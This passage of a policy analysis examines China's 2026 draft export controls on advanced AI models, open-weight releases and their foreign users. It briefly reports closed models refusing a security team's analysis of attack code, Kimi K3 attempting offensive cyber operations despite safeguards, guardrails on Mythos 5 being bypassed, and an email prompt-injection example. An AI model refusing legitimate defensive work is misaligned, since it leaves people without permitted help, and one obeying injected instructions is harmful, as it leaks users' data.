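If the ministry accepts "the public", officials can no longer judge an export in the usual way, by whether the buyer is trustworthy and what it plans to do. They can consider only what the model can do and what data went into it. They also have to let everyone have the model or no one, so they can't approve a release for Brazil and refuse it for the United States. That probably protects open releases in ordinary times, because refusing one means refusing it to China's friends as well.

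American officials solved a similar problem with encryption software, which was once under strict export controls. Programmers could publish encryption source code worldwide after emailing its web address to the Commerce Department and the National Security Agency. In 2021 the Commerce Department dropped the email requirement for standard encryption. A Chinese form with fields for the model's name and download page would work the same way, and a lab could fill it in on launch day.

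### What DeepSeek and MiniMax completed

The best-known evidence that the system is harmless is a single sentence from Yuyuan Tantian, which wrote late on 22 October that DeepSeek and MiniMax had smoothly completed registration "并完成开源和海外授权使用", literally "and completed open-sourcing and overseas licensed use". In the English version that Stan quoted, the companies had "obtained open-source and overseas licensing rights".

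The Chinese wording describes the companies as registering and then going ahead, while the English describes them as being given a right. *China won't stop its AI from going global* pointed out that people abroad were already using DeepSeek's models, so DeepSeek hardly needed such a right.

The evidence is also stronger for MiniMax than for DeepSeek. MiniMax confirmed its registration to the Hong Kong stock exchange the next day, and a listed company can face serious penalties for misleading investors. The only evidence for DeepSeek is the state-linked account, which named no source. Neither company immediately replied to Reuters.

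Still, the episode shows that the registration system can work fast. The ministries published the announcement on a Friday afternoon, and the account reported both registrations the following Thursday, four working days later. If the commerce ministry had wanted to obstruct labs, it had an early chance to do so at registration.

It is much weaker evidence about licences, since nobody has to approve a registration. The two companies may also have had an unusually easy time, because the ministry badly needed good news that week. The registrations had clearly become publicity for the policy by 23 October, when, according to AsiaOne, the same account posted that internet users overseas were urging other Chinese open-source models to follow suit.

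MiniMax's models are probably far below the size limit, so they may not be comparable to the models in dispute. A company that registers a model just to be safe learns little about how officials would treat a 3-trillion-parameter flagship.

### Releases since 16 October

In July, Gradient Flow suggested that the first real signal would be how Chinese labs shipped their next models. Before the draft, lab leaders had reported no government pressure to close their models, according to Asia Society. The main open releases reported since 16 October are these:

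| Developer | Release | Date | Licence needed under the draft? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | DeepInfer, its in-house software for running models | 20 October | Not as a large model, though another entry might apply |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.3 weights | Available by 22 October, possibly before the 16th | Only if it ranks in the top ten |
| MiniMax | Several recent and planned models | Registered by 23 October | Only if they rank in the top ten |
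| Moonshot AI | Kimi K3.1 Pro, full weights | Shortly before 21 November | Yes, because of its size |

The last column doesn't account for the entries on training data and cyber security, which could apply to any of these models. The list also leaves out the small models that Chinese labs publish all the time.

Yicai's *DeepSeek、MiniMax已完成开源和海外授权使用* (2026) links to its 20 October coverage of DeepInfer, software DeepSeek had built for its own servers. Publishing it helps other companies run models cheaply. If DeepSeek had expected trouble over openness, it probably would not have released more of its technology four days after the announcement.

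Kimi K3.1 Pro is the strongest case in the table because it belongs to the group of models that critics expected to disappear. But Moonshot published it before any licence was required, so the release doesn't test the new procedure.

No lab is known to have delayed or withheld a model because of the rules. Baidu had closed ERNIE 5.0 before the draft came out, and it's uncertain whether Alibaba has published the full-size Qwen3.8-Max, so neither model is strong evidence of the new policy's effect. A delay would be hard to spot because labs seldom announce when they will upload weights. The gap between a model's API launch and its open release would be easier to track. If Moonshot's gap grew from two weeks to ten after licensing began, while the gap for models below the thresholds stayed the same, the licence would be the likely cause.

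### The TikTok precedent

Beijing has used the Catalogue in a prominent AI case before. In August 2020, President Trump ordered ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business. Two weeks later, on 28 August, the Chinese ministries published a revised Catalogue that took effect immediately. JETRO's *輸出禁止・輸出制限技術目録の概要* (2021) calls it the first major revision in 12 years. The revision added restrictions on software that recommends content to users based on their data, which is the core of TikTok. The next day, Cui Fan, the trade professor who defended the 2026 draft, said through Xinhua that ByteDance should consider whether it had to halt the sale talks.

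ByteDance applied to the city of Beijing's commerce bureau for a licence in September 2020, as the rules on provincial review require, but nobody expected city officials to decide alone. No decision ever became public. The Biden administration shelved the forced sale of TikTok's American business a few months later, and the question came back only when Congress passed a new law in 2024. ByteDance handed control of the business to a joint venture in January 2026, after the American and Chinese governments had negotiated over it.

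The worry for open weights is that an application could go unanswered. The regulations set a limit of 30 working days, but it made no visible difference in ByteDance's case. Officials never had to refuse the application, because they could leave it pending while they waited to see what Washington did. Washington caused some of the delay, however, so the case doesn't prove that Beijing would have stalled a sale that everyone else wanted to complete.

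Otherwise the resemblance is limited. ByteDance had never published its algorithm, and a foreign government was forcing it to sell to a small group of American buyers. By withholding the licence, Beijing could affect the terms of a deal worth tens of billions of dollars. A lab that publishes its weights has no buyer to bargain with. The ministries also offered nothing like automatic licensing in 2020. The two cases would be much more alike if Chinese models became part of trade talks with Washington, because officials would then have a reason unrelated to the model to delay an application.

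### The Manus precedent

More recently, on 27 April 2026, China's planning agency ordered the unwinding of Meta's purchase of Manus, an AI agent company that had moved to Singapore before the sale. Trivium China described the order as Beijing pulling "a new lever", and ETO's *Chinese AI undercuts American models* (2026), a digest of Chinese-language sources, also records it. In January, *The Double-edged Sword of China's Export Control Application in Southeast Asia* (Gong, 2026) had warned that Southeast Asia was no longer a low-risk "buffer zone" for Chinese technology companies.

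According to Agentic Phenomenology's *China AI* (2026), the agency relied on the security review of foreign investment, the Catalogue and the rules on sending data abroad. If so, Beijing could have blocked the sale through investment review alone, even with a smooth licensing procedure for technology exports.

Officials also used less formal means that spring. Over several weeks, the same agency had privately told several leading AI companies to get government approval before taking American money, according to QOSHE's *China is requiring government approval for U.S. investment in Chinese AI companies* (2026), which cites Bloomberg. Officials could ask a lab to hold back a model in the same way. Outsiders would then see no refusals under automatic licensing, because the labs that expected a refusal had never applied.

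But most of what Beijing did to Manus has no equivalent for a published model. The agency could order Meta to give up Manus because the company still existed in one place and had owners who could take it back, while a published model can't be recalled from everyone who has downloaded it. If Beijing objected only to an American takeover, open releases should be safe. If it objected to Meta acquiring Chinese technology, an open release is worse than a sale, because Meta can download the model for free.

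## What Beijing gains and risks by keeping models open

If the draft takes effect, officials will be able to keep a large new model in China, but they have good reasons not to. Open models win customers for Chinese companies and give Beijing something useful to offer poorer countries. But hackers and foreign competitors can download them too. In the summer of 2026, officials reportedly discussed much tougher limits than those in the October draft, which suggests they have considered whether the risks of openness outweigh the benefits.

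### From the Anthropic controls to the October draft

On 2 June 2026 the Trump administration asked American AI companies to submit new models for voluntary government testing for 30 days before release, to see whether the models could exploit security flaws. Anthropic then released Fable, a reportedly safer version of its Mythos model, without the test, according to *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026), a brief from FDD, a Washington research institute.

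On 12 June, the US Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from accessing Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. RANE links the decision to an Amazon report that researchers had got past Mythos 5's guardrails. Anthropic disabled both models worldwide, according to Fortune (2026), and two weeks later the department let it offer Mythos 5 again to a small group that included cyber defenders. The department lifted all the controls on 30 June, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) called the department's legal approach novel because it treated giving someone access to a model as an export.

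On 7 July Reuters reported that Chinese officials had spent the past month discussing limits on foreign access to China's most advanced models, including unreleased ones. The commerce ministry led the talks, according to three unnamed sources quoted in Nairametrics' *China moves to restrict global access to its most advanced AI models* (2026). Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai took part in the talks, which covered closed and open-weight models. Quartz (2026) noted that there was no timeline and no certainty that any limits would follow.

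Beijing was probably copying Washington in part, but some of its concerns were older. Trivium China's *Beijing considers limiting access to advanced models* (2026) suggested that China had seen the US government controlling access to tools like Mythos and wanted similar control. By 1 June, before the Anthropic controls, China had announced that it would scrutinize overseas technology and data deals more closely from 1 July, according to Invezz's *China’s tech transfer crackdown puts global dealmakers on notice* (2026). Those rules also covered indirect transfers through staffing and training abroad.

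According to Entrepreneur Asia Pacific's *China Weighs Export Curbs on Advanced AI Models and Chip Designs*, the Financial Times reported a wider set of proposals on 21 July, citing two people involved in the discussions. The proposals covered model weights, training data, chip designs and foreign takeovers of promising start-ups. The industry's warnings about slower innovation responded to these proposals.

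Relations with Washington then improved for a while. After Xi visited the United States in September, the two governments agreed to cut tariffs on $30 billion of goods and start talks on AI, according to China Money Network (2026). They also set up a channel for reporting incidents involving advanced AI. The draft export controls followed in mid-October.

### July's options and October's draft

| Subject | Reportedly discussed by July | October package |
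|---|---|---|
| Weights of the most advanced models | Stopping foreign users from downloading them | Licence, with automatic licensing promised for open releases |
| Online access from abroad | Possible limits in the Reuters account; no limits in the Financial Times account | Outside the rules |
| Training data | Limits on sending it abroad | Controls on models trained on core or important data |
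| AI chips designed in China | Barring foreign companies such as TSMC from making them | Automatic licensing promised for manufacture abroad |
| Foreign takeovers | Tighter oversight | Registration before control changes hands |
| Theft or leaks of AI technology | An offence under the National Security Law | Not covered |
| Funding for AI start-ups | Restrictions | Not covered |

The biggest change is on chips, where a possible ban on foreign manufacture became a promise of easier exports. A ban would have badly hurt Chinese companies, so their objections may well have changed officials' minds. But officials may also have suggested some options only to see how people reacted. Gradient Flow noted that one proposal in circulation came from a roundtable of legal scholars and had no official status.

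The draft also doesn't give Beijing the function that Trivium thought Beijing wanted, because it doesn't cover online access. If a Chinese lab launched an API and the model proved dangerously good at hacking, officials could use the new entries to keep the model's weights in China, but not to stop foreigners from using the API.

### What openness earns

Chinese labs are short of chips, and they can't use the same chips to serve foreign users and train their next model at the same time. If a lab releases its weights, a cloud company in Frankfurt can download them and run the model on its own machines. Webster lists this among the benefits of openness, along with the publicity that helps start-ups attract investors and staff.

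Openness can also bring in money. Moonshot and Alibaba have sought a share of the revenue that outside hosts earn from their models. Alibaba had offered the strongest version of Qwen 3.6 only through an API, which Webster thinks was most likely a business decision. With Qwen 3.8, it resumed releasing the weights of its "Max" models. TechRepublic reports that demand for Kimi K3 helped raise Moonshot's annual recurring revenue to $300 million.

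Cheap Chinese models also appeal to Beijing because they put pressure on American companies' prices. Washington has made this easier. FDD, which favours tighter controls on chip sales to China, complained that erratic US policy had driven more American companies to Chinese models. It also cited reports that Microsoft was considering hosting a version of DeepSeek in the United States.

Outside developers improve the models too. They find bugs, write software to run them on other kinds of chips, and adapt them to languages that the original lab neglected. The lab can use whatever they publish, but it doesn't see private versions, such as one a bank trains on its own records. This benefit is probably smaller than the others, since outside developers can't easily do the expensive training that produces a new flagship model.

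Influence in developing countries may matter most to Chinese leaders. In July, Xi promised these countries 5,000 places on AI training programmes and seminars over five years, cooperation centres with six regional groups and access for 30 countries to an AI weather-warning system. The training places amount to only 1,000 a year for the whole developing world. Matt Sheehan (2026), in *Xi Jinping's Big AI Speech, Annotated*, suspected that China would follow through less than it did on its Belt and Road infrastructure programme, because the government has less money. Open models, by contrast, already exist, and sharing them with another country costs Beijing almost nothing. Semafor reported that limits on open models could undermine China's claim to offer poorer countries a cheaper and less restrictive alternative to American AI.

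In DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of expert comments on Xi's speech, Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China described the popularity of Chinese open models as a chance to cultivate "global dependency on the Chinese stack". The stack is everything an AI product runs on, from chips and cloud services to the model. Model weights create the least dependency, since a ministry that runs Qwen on its own American chips depends on China only for the next version. Open weights help Chinese companies win users abroad, but the companies have to sell something else to keep them.

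### How firmly Xi backed openness

Several observers took Xi's speech in Shanghai on 17 July as a strong commitment to open-source models. Semafor's *Xi Jinping casts himself as leader of new AI world order* (2026) described Xi as vowing to use them to challenge American dominance. Trivium China's *Regulating open source* (2026) said Beijing would press its open-source advantage for as long as possible, but also expected stronger controls on new open models and their weights.

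Xi's speech was more cautious about open source than the headlines suggested. Sheehan, a specialist in Chinese AI policy, found only one line on the subject, very similar to one in China's 2023 proposal on global AI governance. Because so much of the speech was a pitch to other countries, he had expected a stronger endorsement if Beijing were fully committed. Near the end, Xi quoted an old saying about wise people adapting to change and called for constant improvement in measures against "loss of control". Sheehan took this as a sign that Xi was describing the current plan and reserving the right to change it.

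Webster also sees the balance between openness and security as unresolved, and traces the wording on open source to China's 2017 AI plan. There it referred to shared software and research in general, years before anyone could download a Chinese rival to ChatGPT, so it is weak evidence that Beijing has decided how to treat the weights of a 3-trillion-parameter model.

The warnings were more of a departure. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies wrote in DigiChina's collection that they were Xi's first known mention of losing control of AI specifically. On 8 July he had already called AI an "increasingly apparent double-edged sword", according to Trivium China's *Xi Jinping grows wary of AI risks* (2026). But Chinese officials use "control" in several senses, including state control over technology, so these remarks don't show that Xi shares the fears of Western AI safety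 researchers.

### Hacking and other dangerous abilities

The evidence on how well Chinese models can hack is mixed. RANE says Z.ai's GLM 5.2 is almost as good as Mythos at finding software vulnerabilities. A US–UK government analysis that Webster cites rated the leading Chinese models well behind the American ones in offensive cyber ability. Both assessments could be right, because finding a flaw is only one part of an attack. The same analysis found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop the model from attempting offensive operations, and Moonshot published K3's weights anyway.

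Beijing could have stopped K3's release if it had thought the danger unacceptable. Webster gives two reasons why it might allow even a stronger model. First, Chinese systems were already vulnerable to capable states such as the United States, so a new model changes an existing threat rather than creating a new one. Second, an attacker needs skill and computing power as well as the weights. When Mythos found old flaws in widely used software, it had help from a team of experts backed by Anthropic's resources. The second reason will weaken as models need less expert help.

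AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that Chinese companies are trying to build their own versions of Mythos. If one succeeds, officials will probably want Chinese banks, power companies and ministries to find and fix flaws in their own systems before everyone else gets the model. Officials could delay releasing the weights for a few months or ask the lab to publish a weaker version. Anthropic did roughly this with Mythos, giving it to trusted organisations before releasing a less capable version to the public.

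Beijing might also restrict open models because they could help people make biological or chemical weapons. Webster thinks a laboratory demonstration that a model could help create a new pathogen might persuade Chinese leaders to act. They could still leave most releases open and require AI labs to remove dangerous material from the training data.

Webster doubts the common expectation that the Communist Party will close open models because dissidents might use them. Anyone trying to reach a large Chinese audience has to pass several layers of identity checks and surveillance, whichever model they used to write the message, and running the strongest models at full capacity can take millions of dollars of hardware.

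### Losing companies and know-how

Arcesati wasn't sure whether the talks about export controls reflected fear of dangerous AI or fear of losing technology. The Financial Times headline, as listed by the Hoover Institution (2026), pointed to fear of losing technology, with Beijing consulting on "ways to stop west acquiring its advanced technologies and star start-ups". The October package addresses both fears through its proposed ban on malicious-code tools and its registration of takeovers.

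Beijing has little reason to stop open releases for fear of takeovers, but more reason to stop them for fear of copying. A foreign rival that has a model's weights can study the model's design and generate as many training examples as it likes. FDD says officials discussed harsher criminal penalties for distilling Chinese models. Such penalties would make little sense for a model under a permissive open licence, because its developer has already let anyone use it.

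The best-known Chinese research on the Catalogue also fails to make much of a case for closing models. In March 2026 researchers from four government-affiliated institutes published a method for choosing which technologies to restrict. The South China Morning Post drew attention to the paper on 1 June, and Cory Combs summarised it six days later in the Trivium China newsletter sent out by Andrew Polk. The researchers wanted a more strategic Catalogue, based on how the United States selects technologies for control. They would restrict a technology only if it passed three tests:

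- **Necessity.** The technology is strategically important, and China leads the world in it.
- **Feasibility.** It is mature enough to control, and buyers can't easily get a substitute elsewhere.
- **Impact.** Restricting it wouldn't cost China more than its rivals in lost innovation, jobs or trade.

An ordinary open-weight flagship would probably not pass this test. China leads in open models, but the best American closed models are still ahead, and buyers who lose access to a Chinese model can pay for one of those. If China restricted the model, it would also lose foreign users and goodwill, and American companies would face one less cheap competitor. A model that could hack into power stations might pass more easily, especially if officials counted security as part of the impact.

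The researchers tried their method in seven fields, including information technology, and identified 63 technologies in which China leads or is competing for the lead. They lacked the time and data to assess substitutes or impact, the two factors that matter most for open models. Combs expected the paper to inform debate at the highest levels, reasoning that such research appears only when leaders want options. That may be so, but the paper isn't government policy, and its arguments support controls on factory processes better than they support keeping language models in China.

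### Leverage over Washington

China has repeatedly used export controls in its disputes with the United States. In June 2026, after Washington expanded a blacklist of Chinese companies, Beijing barred exporters from supplying dual-use goods to ten American defence, aerospace and rare-earth companies, according to Brussels Signal's *China hits 10 US defence and rare-earth firms with export curbs* (2026). On 5 August it prohibited dealings with seven more American entities and tightened controls on drone-related exports to the United States, according to CMS's *China strengthens counter-sanctions and export control regime* (2026). RSIS's *From “Apprentice” to Practitioner* (2026), a commentary from a Singapore research school, attributes part of the system's strength to "calibrated discretion and opacity", and the automatic licence could give officials some of each.

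Withholding open models would give Beijing little leverage over the United States. Beijing can refuse rare earths to one American factory and keep selling them to others, but it can't choose who downloads a public model. American start-ups that rely on cheap Chinese models would suffer, while OpenAI and Anthropic would gain customers. The US government has already told its civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI, so a threat to withhold the next model might not worry it much.

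Commercial contracts would give Beijing more precise leverage. If Moonshot and Alibaba come to rely on revenue-sharing deals with foreign hosts, officials could hold up a deal with an American cloud company while approving one in Brazil. The licensing system becomes more useful as a bargaining tool as more labs move from unrestricted public licences to private agreements.

The draft may have some value in negotiations because officials can soften or tighten it before it takes effect. Trump met Xi in Shenzhen in November, the month the comment period closed. Days before Trump left, the US Commerce Department closed a loophole that had let Chinese developers rent American computing power in overseas data centres, according to *Recursive Self-Denial*, by the research firm Rhodium Group. In early December the AI entries were still not final, and Beijing had not used them to respond to the new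 US rule. Rhodium expects concern about Chinese retaliation to help keep Washington from committing fully to tougher controls, but nothing suggests that this concern is mainly about language models.

### What could bring a real restriction

A serious cyberattack traced to a Chinese open model is the most likely reason Beijing would restrict open releases. An attack would carry more weight than a high score on a hacking test because it could damage Chinese systems and embarrass Beijing abroad. Webster compares the possible recriminations to those over Covid. Officials would probably stop or delay the most capable releases and leave smaller models alone, since stopping all releases would give up most of the benefits of openness.

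Beijing may also get some warning of dangerous capabilities. Webster reports a consensus in Silicon Valley that the leading Chinese open models are about six months behind the leading American ones, and Chinese experts told him that the Americans would probably run into extraordinary dangers first. If an American model caused a disaster in March, Beijing would have time to hold back a similar Chinese model due in September. The warning time would shrink as Chinese labs caught up. A lab that took the lead would have no warning, and it would also have more secrets worth keeping.

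A breakdown of the trade truce would not necessarily lead Beijing to restrict open models. It would give officials a reason to leave licence applications unanswered, particularly if Washington put Chinese model developers on its Entity List, which restricts exports to named foreign companies. In *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, Zhou (2026) wrote in mid-October that fears of such a listing had circulated for two months but that no listing had followed. However, a trade war would also make open models more useful to Beijing, because they undercut American companies and help China win over third countries. Officials might therefore prefer to retaliate by restricting mineral exports and keep the models available abroad.

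Better access to chips could also weaken the case for openness. Rhodium estimates that, under a more transactional American policy, the United States would have three to five times as much computing power as Chinese companies in 2030, down from a peak of seven times in 2027. Under strict enforcement, it would have 12 times as much in 2027 and between 5 and 17 times as much in 2030. Chinese labs with plenty of chips could serve foreign customers themselves and would rely less on outside hosts. Tighter American chip controls may therefore help keep Chinese models open, at least while the labs still have the resources to train them.

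## What users outside China would lose if new releases stopped

If Chinese labs stopped publishing weights, users abroad would keep the models they had but get no new versions. A cloud company that sells access to the newest open models would notice within weeks, while a company that uses a model to sort invoices might not notice for years.

The loss also depends on which releases stopped. Officials could hold back only the models that need a licence under the draft, leaving labs free to publish small and mid-sized ones. A complete stop would hurt far more people, but the draft does not require one.

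### How much the world uses Chinese models

Most figures on foreign use come from Hugging Face, which counts downloads of model files, and OpenRouter, which counts the tokens that models process for its customers.

In March, Hugging Face (2026) reported that Chinese models had made up 41% of its downloads over the past year. That figure covers everything on the site, including small tools for search and image recognition. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked only about 1,500 leading language models. Chinese models accounted for 56% of their cumulative downloads by March 2026 (1.15 billion of 2.04 billion).

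Download counts don't show how many people use a model, though, because Hugging Face counts requests for a model's files. An automated test that fetches a small model every night adds 365 downloads a year, while a bank that downloads a model once and copies it to 50 servers adds one. Company totals are even harder to interpret. Alibaba said in August that its Qwen models had more than 3 billion downloads in six months (Rai, 2026, *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google*). Lambert and Brand had counted only 942 million Qwen downloads in total by March, so Alibaba was probably counting more kinds of model or more websites.

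Derivatives are better evidence of dependence, because someone had to adapt the original model. Lambert and Brand found that 70% of new derivatives in February 2026 were built on Chinese models. By August, Qwen alone had 151,448 derivatives on Hugging Face and was gaining roughly 200 a day, according to the platform's summer report, as quoted by Constellation Research. But many derivatives are experiments that hardly anyone uses.

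The often-quoted claim that Chinese models handle 61% of OpenRouter's traffic appears to come from one week in February 2026. *Chinese AI models hit 61% market share on OpenRouter* (Gülen, 2026) reports that Chinese models processed 5.3 trillion of the 8.7 trillion tokens that went to the ten most-used models that week. The whole platform processed about 12.1 trillion tokens, so those Chinese models had 44% of all traffic. The total Chinese share was probably higher, since some less popular models were Chinese too. However, two coding tools had been offering free access to that week's most-used model, MiniMax M2.5, which may have inflated its usage.

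A similar figure from the summer, in eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter*, covers only American companies that use OpenRouter. In early July, Quartz (2026) had put the peak share for that group at 46%.

Chinese models' share of OpenRouter traffic depends heavily on which total is used. In the latest figures, for the week to 22 November, six Chinese models processed 111 trillion of the platform's 210 trillion tokens, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026). That is 53% of all traffic, but 85% of traffic to the top nine models.

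Token counts also overstate cheap models' share of customer spending. Fortune (2026) reported in August that Anthropic had about 12% of OpenRouter's tokens but roughly half of the spending.

Neither platform measures use inside companies. OpenRouter's data excludes requests sent straight to a developer or a cloud company, and models run on a company's own machines. Surveys and payment records cover some of this use, and they suggest that it is much lower than the platforms' figures imply. In June, 5.8% of American businesses that spend on AI used platforms that serve open models, according to *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* by Ramp, which handles companies' payments. Ramp called the adoption of Chinese models "still very low".

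An older survey by the investment firm Menlo Ventures (2025) gives an even lower figure. According to State of AI, which summarises the survey, Chinese open models had 1% of companies' API use. But Menlo invests in Anthropic, and the survey came before the growth of 2026. A company that downloads the weights once and runs them itself barely shows up in any of these figures.

Download figures provide little information about the models that the draft would restrict. Models with fewer than a billion parameters account for 83% of all-time Hugging Face downloads, and those above 100 billion for 1%, according to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026). If Beijing held back every model above 2 trillion parameters, total downloads would hardly change. Even on OpenRouter, the four leading Chinese models in November were all "Flash" versions, a name that labs usually give to their smaller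 and cheaper models.

### What ages in a model that doesn't change

A model continues to do the same tasks as well as it did when it was released, and it may become cheaper to run as engineers improve the chips and software around it. Much of that software comes from projects outside China, whose maintainers would still fix its security holes.

The model has weaknesses of its own, and these are harder to fix. For example, an attacker can hide instructions in an email that trick the model into sending out private data. Developers train newer models to resist known attacks. Without a newer model, a company has to filter the model's inputs, limit what it can do, or fine-tune it against particular attacks. Attackers can also download the same weights and test attacks on their own copy until one works.

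The model also lacks information from after its training date. A company can add recent documents to each request, which works well for a new tax rate but less well for an unfamiliar programming language. Adding features is harder still, and a company that wants to process video, or documents several times longer than its current model can handle, will usually need a new model.

### The start-up that fine-tunes a Chinese model

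Harvey, an American legal technology company, built a model called Tenet by training Moonshot's Kimi K3 further. Harvey says Tenet beats both K3 and the leading American models on complex legal tasks (Nolan, 2026, *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses*). Thomson Reuters adapted Qwen into a document-review model that took over work previously done by Anthropic's Claude.

Both products would keep working if new Chinese releases stopped, but they would fall behind once rivals built on something better. Harvey would then have to repeat its extra training on another model, because changes to K3's weights don't fit a model with a different design. It could reuse its training examples and tests, which are probably worth more to a legal company than the training run. Harvey previously customised closed models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, so it has already changed its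 base once.

API access would only partly replace downloadable weights. A start-up could still send requests to the newest Kimi, but it could train its own version only if Moonshot offered that as a service, and Moonshot could then raise the price or retire the model. A start-up that fine-tunes an 8-billion-parameter Qwen faces much less risk, because labs could almost certainly still publish models of that size under the draft.

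### The company that self-hosts for privacy

A hospital that runs its model on site because it can't send patient records to an outside company would also keep its current model. It couldn't use a Chinese developer's API for the same reason, though it might be allowed to use a closed American model in a nearby data centre under a strict contract. A defence company whose machines have no internet connection couldn't use either.

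Self-hosting also lets users decide what a model will help with. When AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in 2026, its team tried to analyse the captured attack code with leading closed models, but they refused. The team completed the analysis with a compressed version of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on its own machines, The AI Wire reports. An end to new releases would affect security teams sooner than hospitals, because attackers would be using newer models against them.

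### The cloud company that hosts the weights

Cloud companies that host open models depend most on new releases. According to Hugging Face, interest in an open model usually peaks almost immediately after release, and engagement lasts about six weeks on average. A company whose newest model was a year old would still have customers who had already built products on its models, but it would struggle to attract new customers.

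Companies that host open-weight models compete with the developer's own API. If Moonshot stopped publishing weights, customers in Frankfurt who wanted the next Kimi model would have to buy access from Moonshot, and some would have to send their data to China. They might also pay more. When several hosts offer the same model, they undercut each other until the price is close to the cost of running it, whereas a sole seller can charge more.

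The host could try to buy the weights privately. In August, Moonshot was asking Microsoft, Amazon and Google for up to 30% of what they earned from K3, according to Nolan. Under the draft, a private deal for a future model above the thresholds would probably need an ordinary export licence. The large American clouds would survive a refusal because they also sell closed models. Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* points out that these clouds and the chip makers earn money from Chinese models too, so they would also lose revenue. A small host that sells only open models could go out of business.

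### The university research group

Catherine Thorbecke fears that a cutoff would hurt research institutions abroad, and for some kinds of research she is right. Interpretability researchers try to work out what the calculations inside a model represent. They record its internal signals, change some of them and watch how the answer changes. They need the weights to do this, because an ordinary API returns only the answer.

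Safety researchers could still use an API to test whether a model gives dangerous instructions, but they could not use it to test whether fine-tuning removes the model's safeguards.

Existing models would remain useful for years, partly because scientists want to repeat each other's experiments on the same weights. But the findings would become less relevant to newer models. If a dangerous ability first appeared in the models of 2028, a group with only 2026 weights couldn't study the internals of a model that had it.

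Few university groups can afford to run a model of K3's size, and many experiment on much smaller ones. For those groups, models from the American non-profit Ai2 are a good substitute. Ai2 publishes its training data as well as its weights. It also offers copies of its models saved at different points in training, so researchers can see when an ability appeared (Ai2, 2026). Chinese labs rarely publish that much. The few groups that study the largest models would lose the most, and they include some of the most important safety researchers.

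### A company frozen on today's best open model

A software company in Warsaw might download Kimi K3.1 Pro in December 2026 and use it to fix bugs and sort customers' emails. The leading Chinese open models are about six months behind the leading American ones, according to the Silicon Valley consensus that Graham Webster reported. If no more Chinese weights appeared after that download, the company would have no newer Chinese open model to switch to.

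The table shows how many months the company's model would be behind the best closed one, assuming that Chinese models would have stayed six months behind and that the best open model from outside China is always 12 months behind. The 12-month figure is illustrative.

| Date | If the company keeps K3.1 Pro | If it switches to the best non-Chinese open model once that has caught up | If Chinese releases had continued |
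|---|---|---|---|
| December 2026 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| June 2027 | 12 | 12 | 6 |
| December 2027 | 18 | 12 | 6 |
| December 2028 | 30 | 12 | 6 |

If the company never switches models, it falls another month behind every month, but switching to another open model limits the setback to six months of progress. The company's loss therefore depends more on how far other open models are behind the Chinese ones than on how fast closed models improve.

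Six months is also only an average. The venture investor Tunguz compared the best open and closed models on a site where people vote for the better of two answers. Their scores were close for nearly a year after DeepSeek's R1 appeared, but the closed models moved well ahead in 2026.

Being 18 months behind matters a lot for some jobs and not at all for others. If K3.1 Pro sorts 98% of emails correctly, for example, a better model could hardly improve on that. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) argues that most corporate work doesn't need the smartest model available. In a test by Bloomberg and the evaluation company Vals AI, seven American and Chinese models each built a website for an imaginary coffee shop, and most got all the functions right, according to DSHR's Blog (2026).

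A better model could save the company money on fixing bugs, though. Suppose the company gives the model 200 bugs a month and it fixes 75% of them. Engineers have to fix the other 50, which takes 100 hours at two hours each. If the best closed model of December 2027 can fix 90%, only 20 bugs are left, and they take 40 hours. At $50 an hour, the closed model saves $3,000 a month in engineers' time. The company should switch if using the closed model adds less than $3,000 a month to its other costs, and if it is willing to send its code to another company.

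These numbers are invented, but real customers do seem to pay for quality in this kind of work. OpenRouter users spend more on writing and changing software than on any other task. In November, Claude Opus 5.5 received 22% of that spending and K3.1 Pro came second with 10.1%, according to *Chinas Große Sprachmodelle bauen ihren Vorsprung bei der API-Nutzung aus* (陈, 2026). K3.1 Pro would need a licence under the draft, so even a narrow stop would affect one of the few areas where a Chinese model competes for the most valuable work.

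### What could replace the Chinese models

Amazon released Ergo on 1 December 2026 as an American alternative to the Chinese models, with weights that anyone can download. Ergo passed 65% of the tasks on Amazon's own coding test, while Claude Opus 5.5 passed 85% at ten times the cost. Kimi K3.1 Pro did better than Ergo on two coding tests, according to The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026). A company could replace a Chinese model with Ergo today, but its engineers would have to fix more of the bugs themselves.

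Ergo's price matters because many people chose Chinese models to save money. Quartz reported that an OpenRouter analyst told CNBC that open Chinese models cost 60% to 90% less than the top American ones. Ergo is at the cheap end of that range, but the smaller Chinese models are very cheap. Z.ai said in August that it would charge $0.15 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens for GLM-5.3-Flash.

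The French company Mistral released the weights of Large 4, which has a trillion parameters, in late October, according to The Next Web's *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (2026). In July the American start-up Thinking Machines published Inkling, which has 952 billion parameters and accepts text, images and sound (lvwerra, *Hugging Face Hub · Release Report*, 2026). Both models have about a third as many parameters as Kimi K3, so they should be easier to run, though size alone doesn't show how good they are.

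Some evidence also suggests that people choose non-Chinese models when good ones are available. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra was among the nine most-used models on OpenRouter in November. Lambert and Brand compared large models with others of similar size and found that OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super had 17 to 20 times as many downloads as expected, while DeepSeek V3.2 had fewer.

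The popularity of Chinese open models doesn't show how much users depend on them. According to the same report, the best Chinese open models in early 2026 were only slightly ahead of the American ones in quality, but far ahead in use. Since downloads are free, most people take the best model they can run. If that model disappeared, many would switch to the second best and lose only a little quality.

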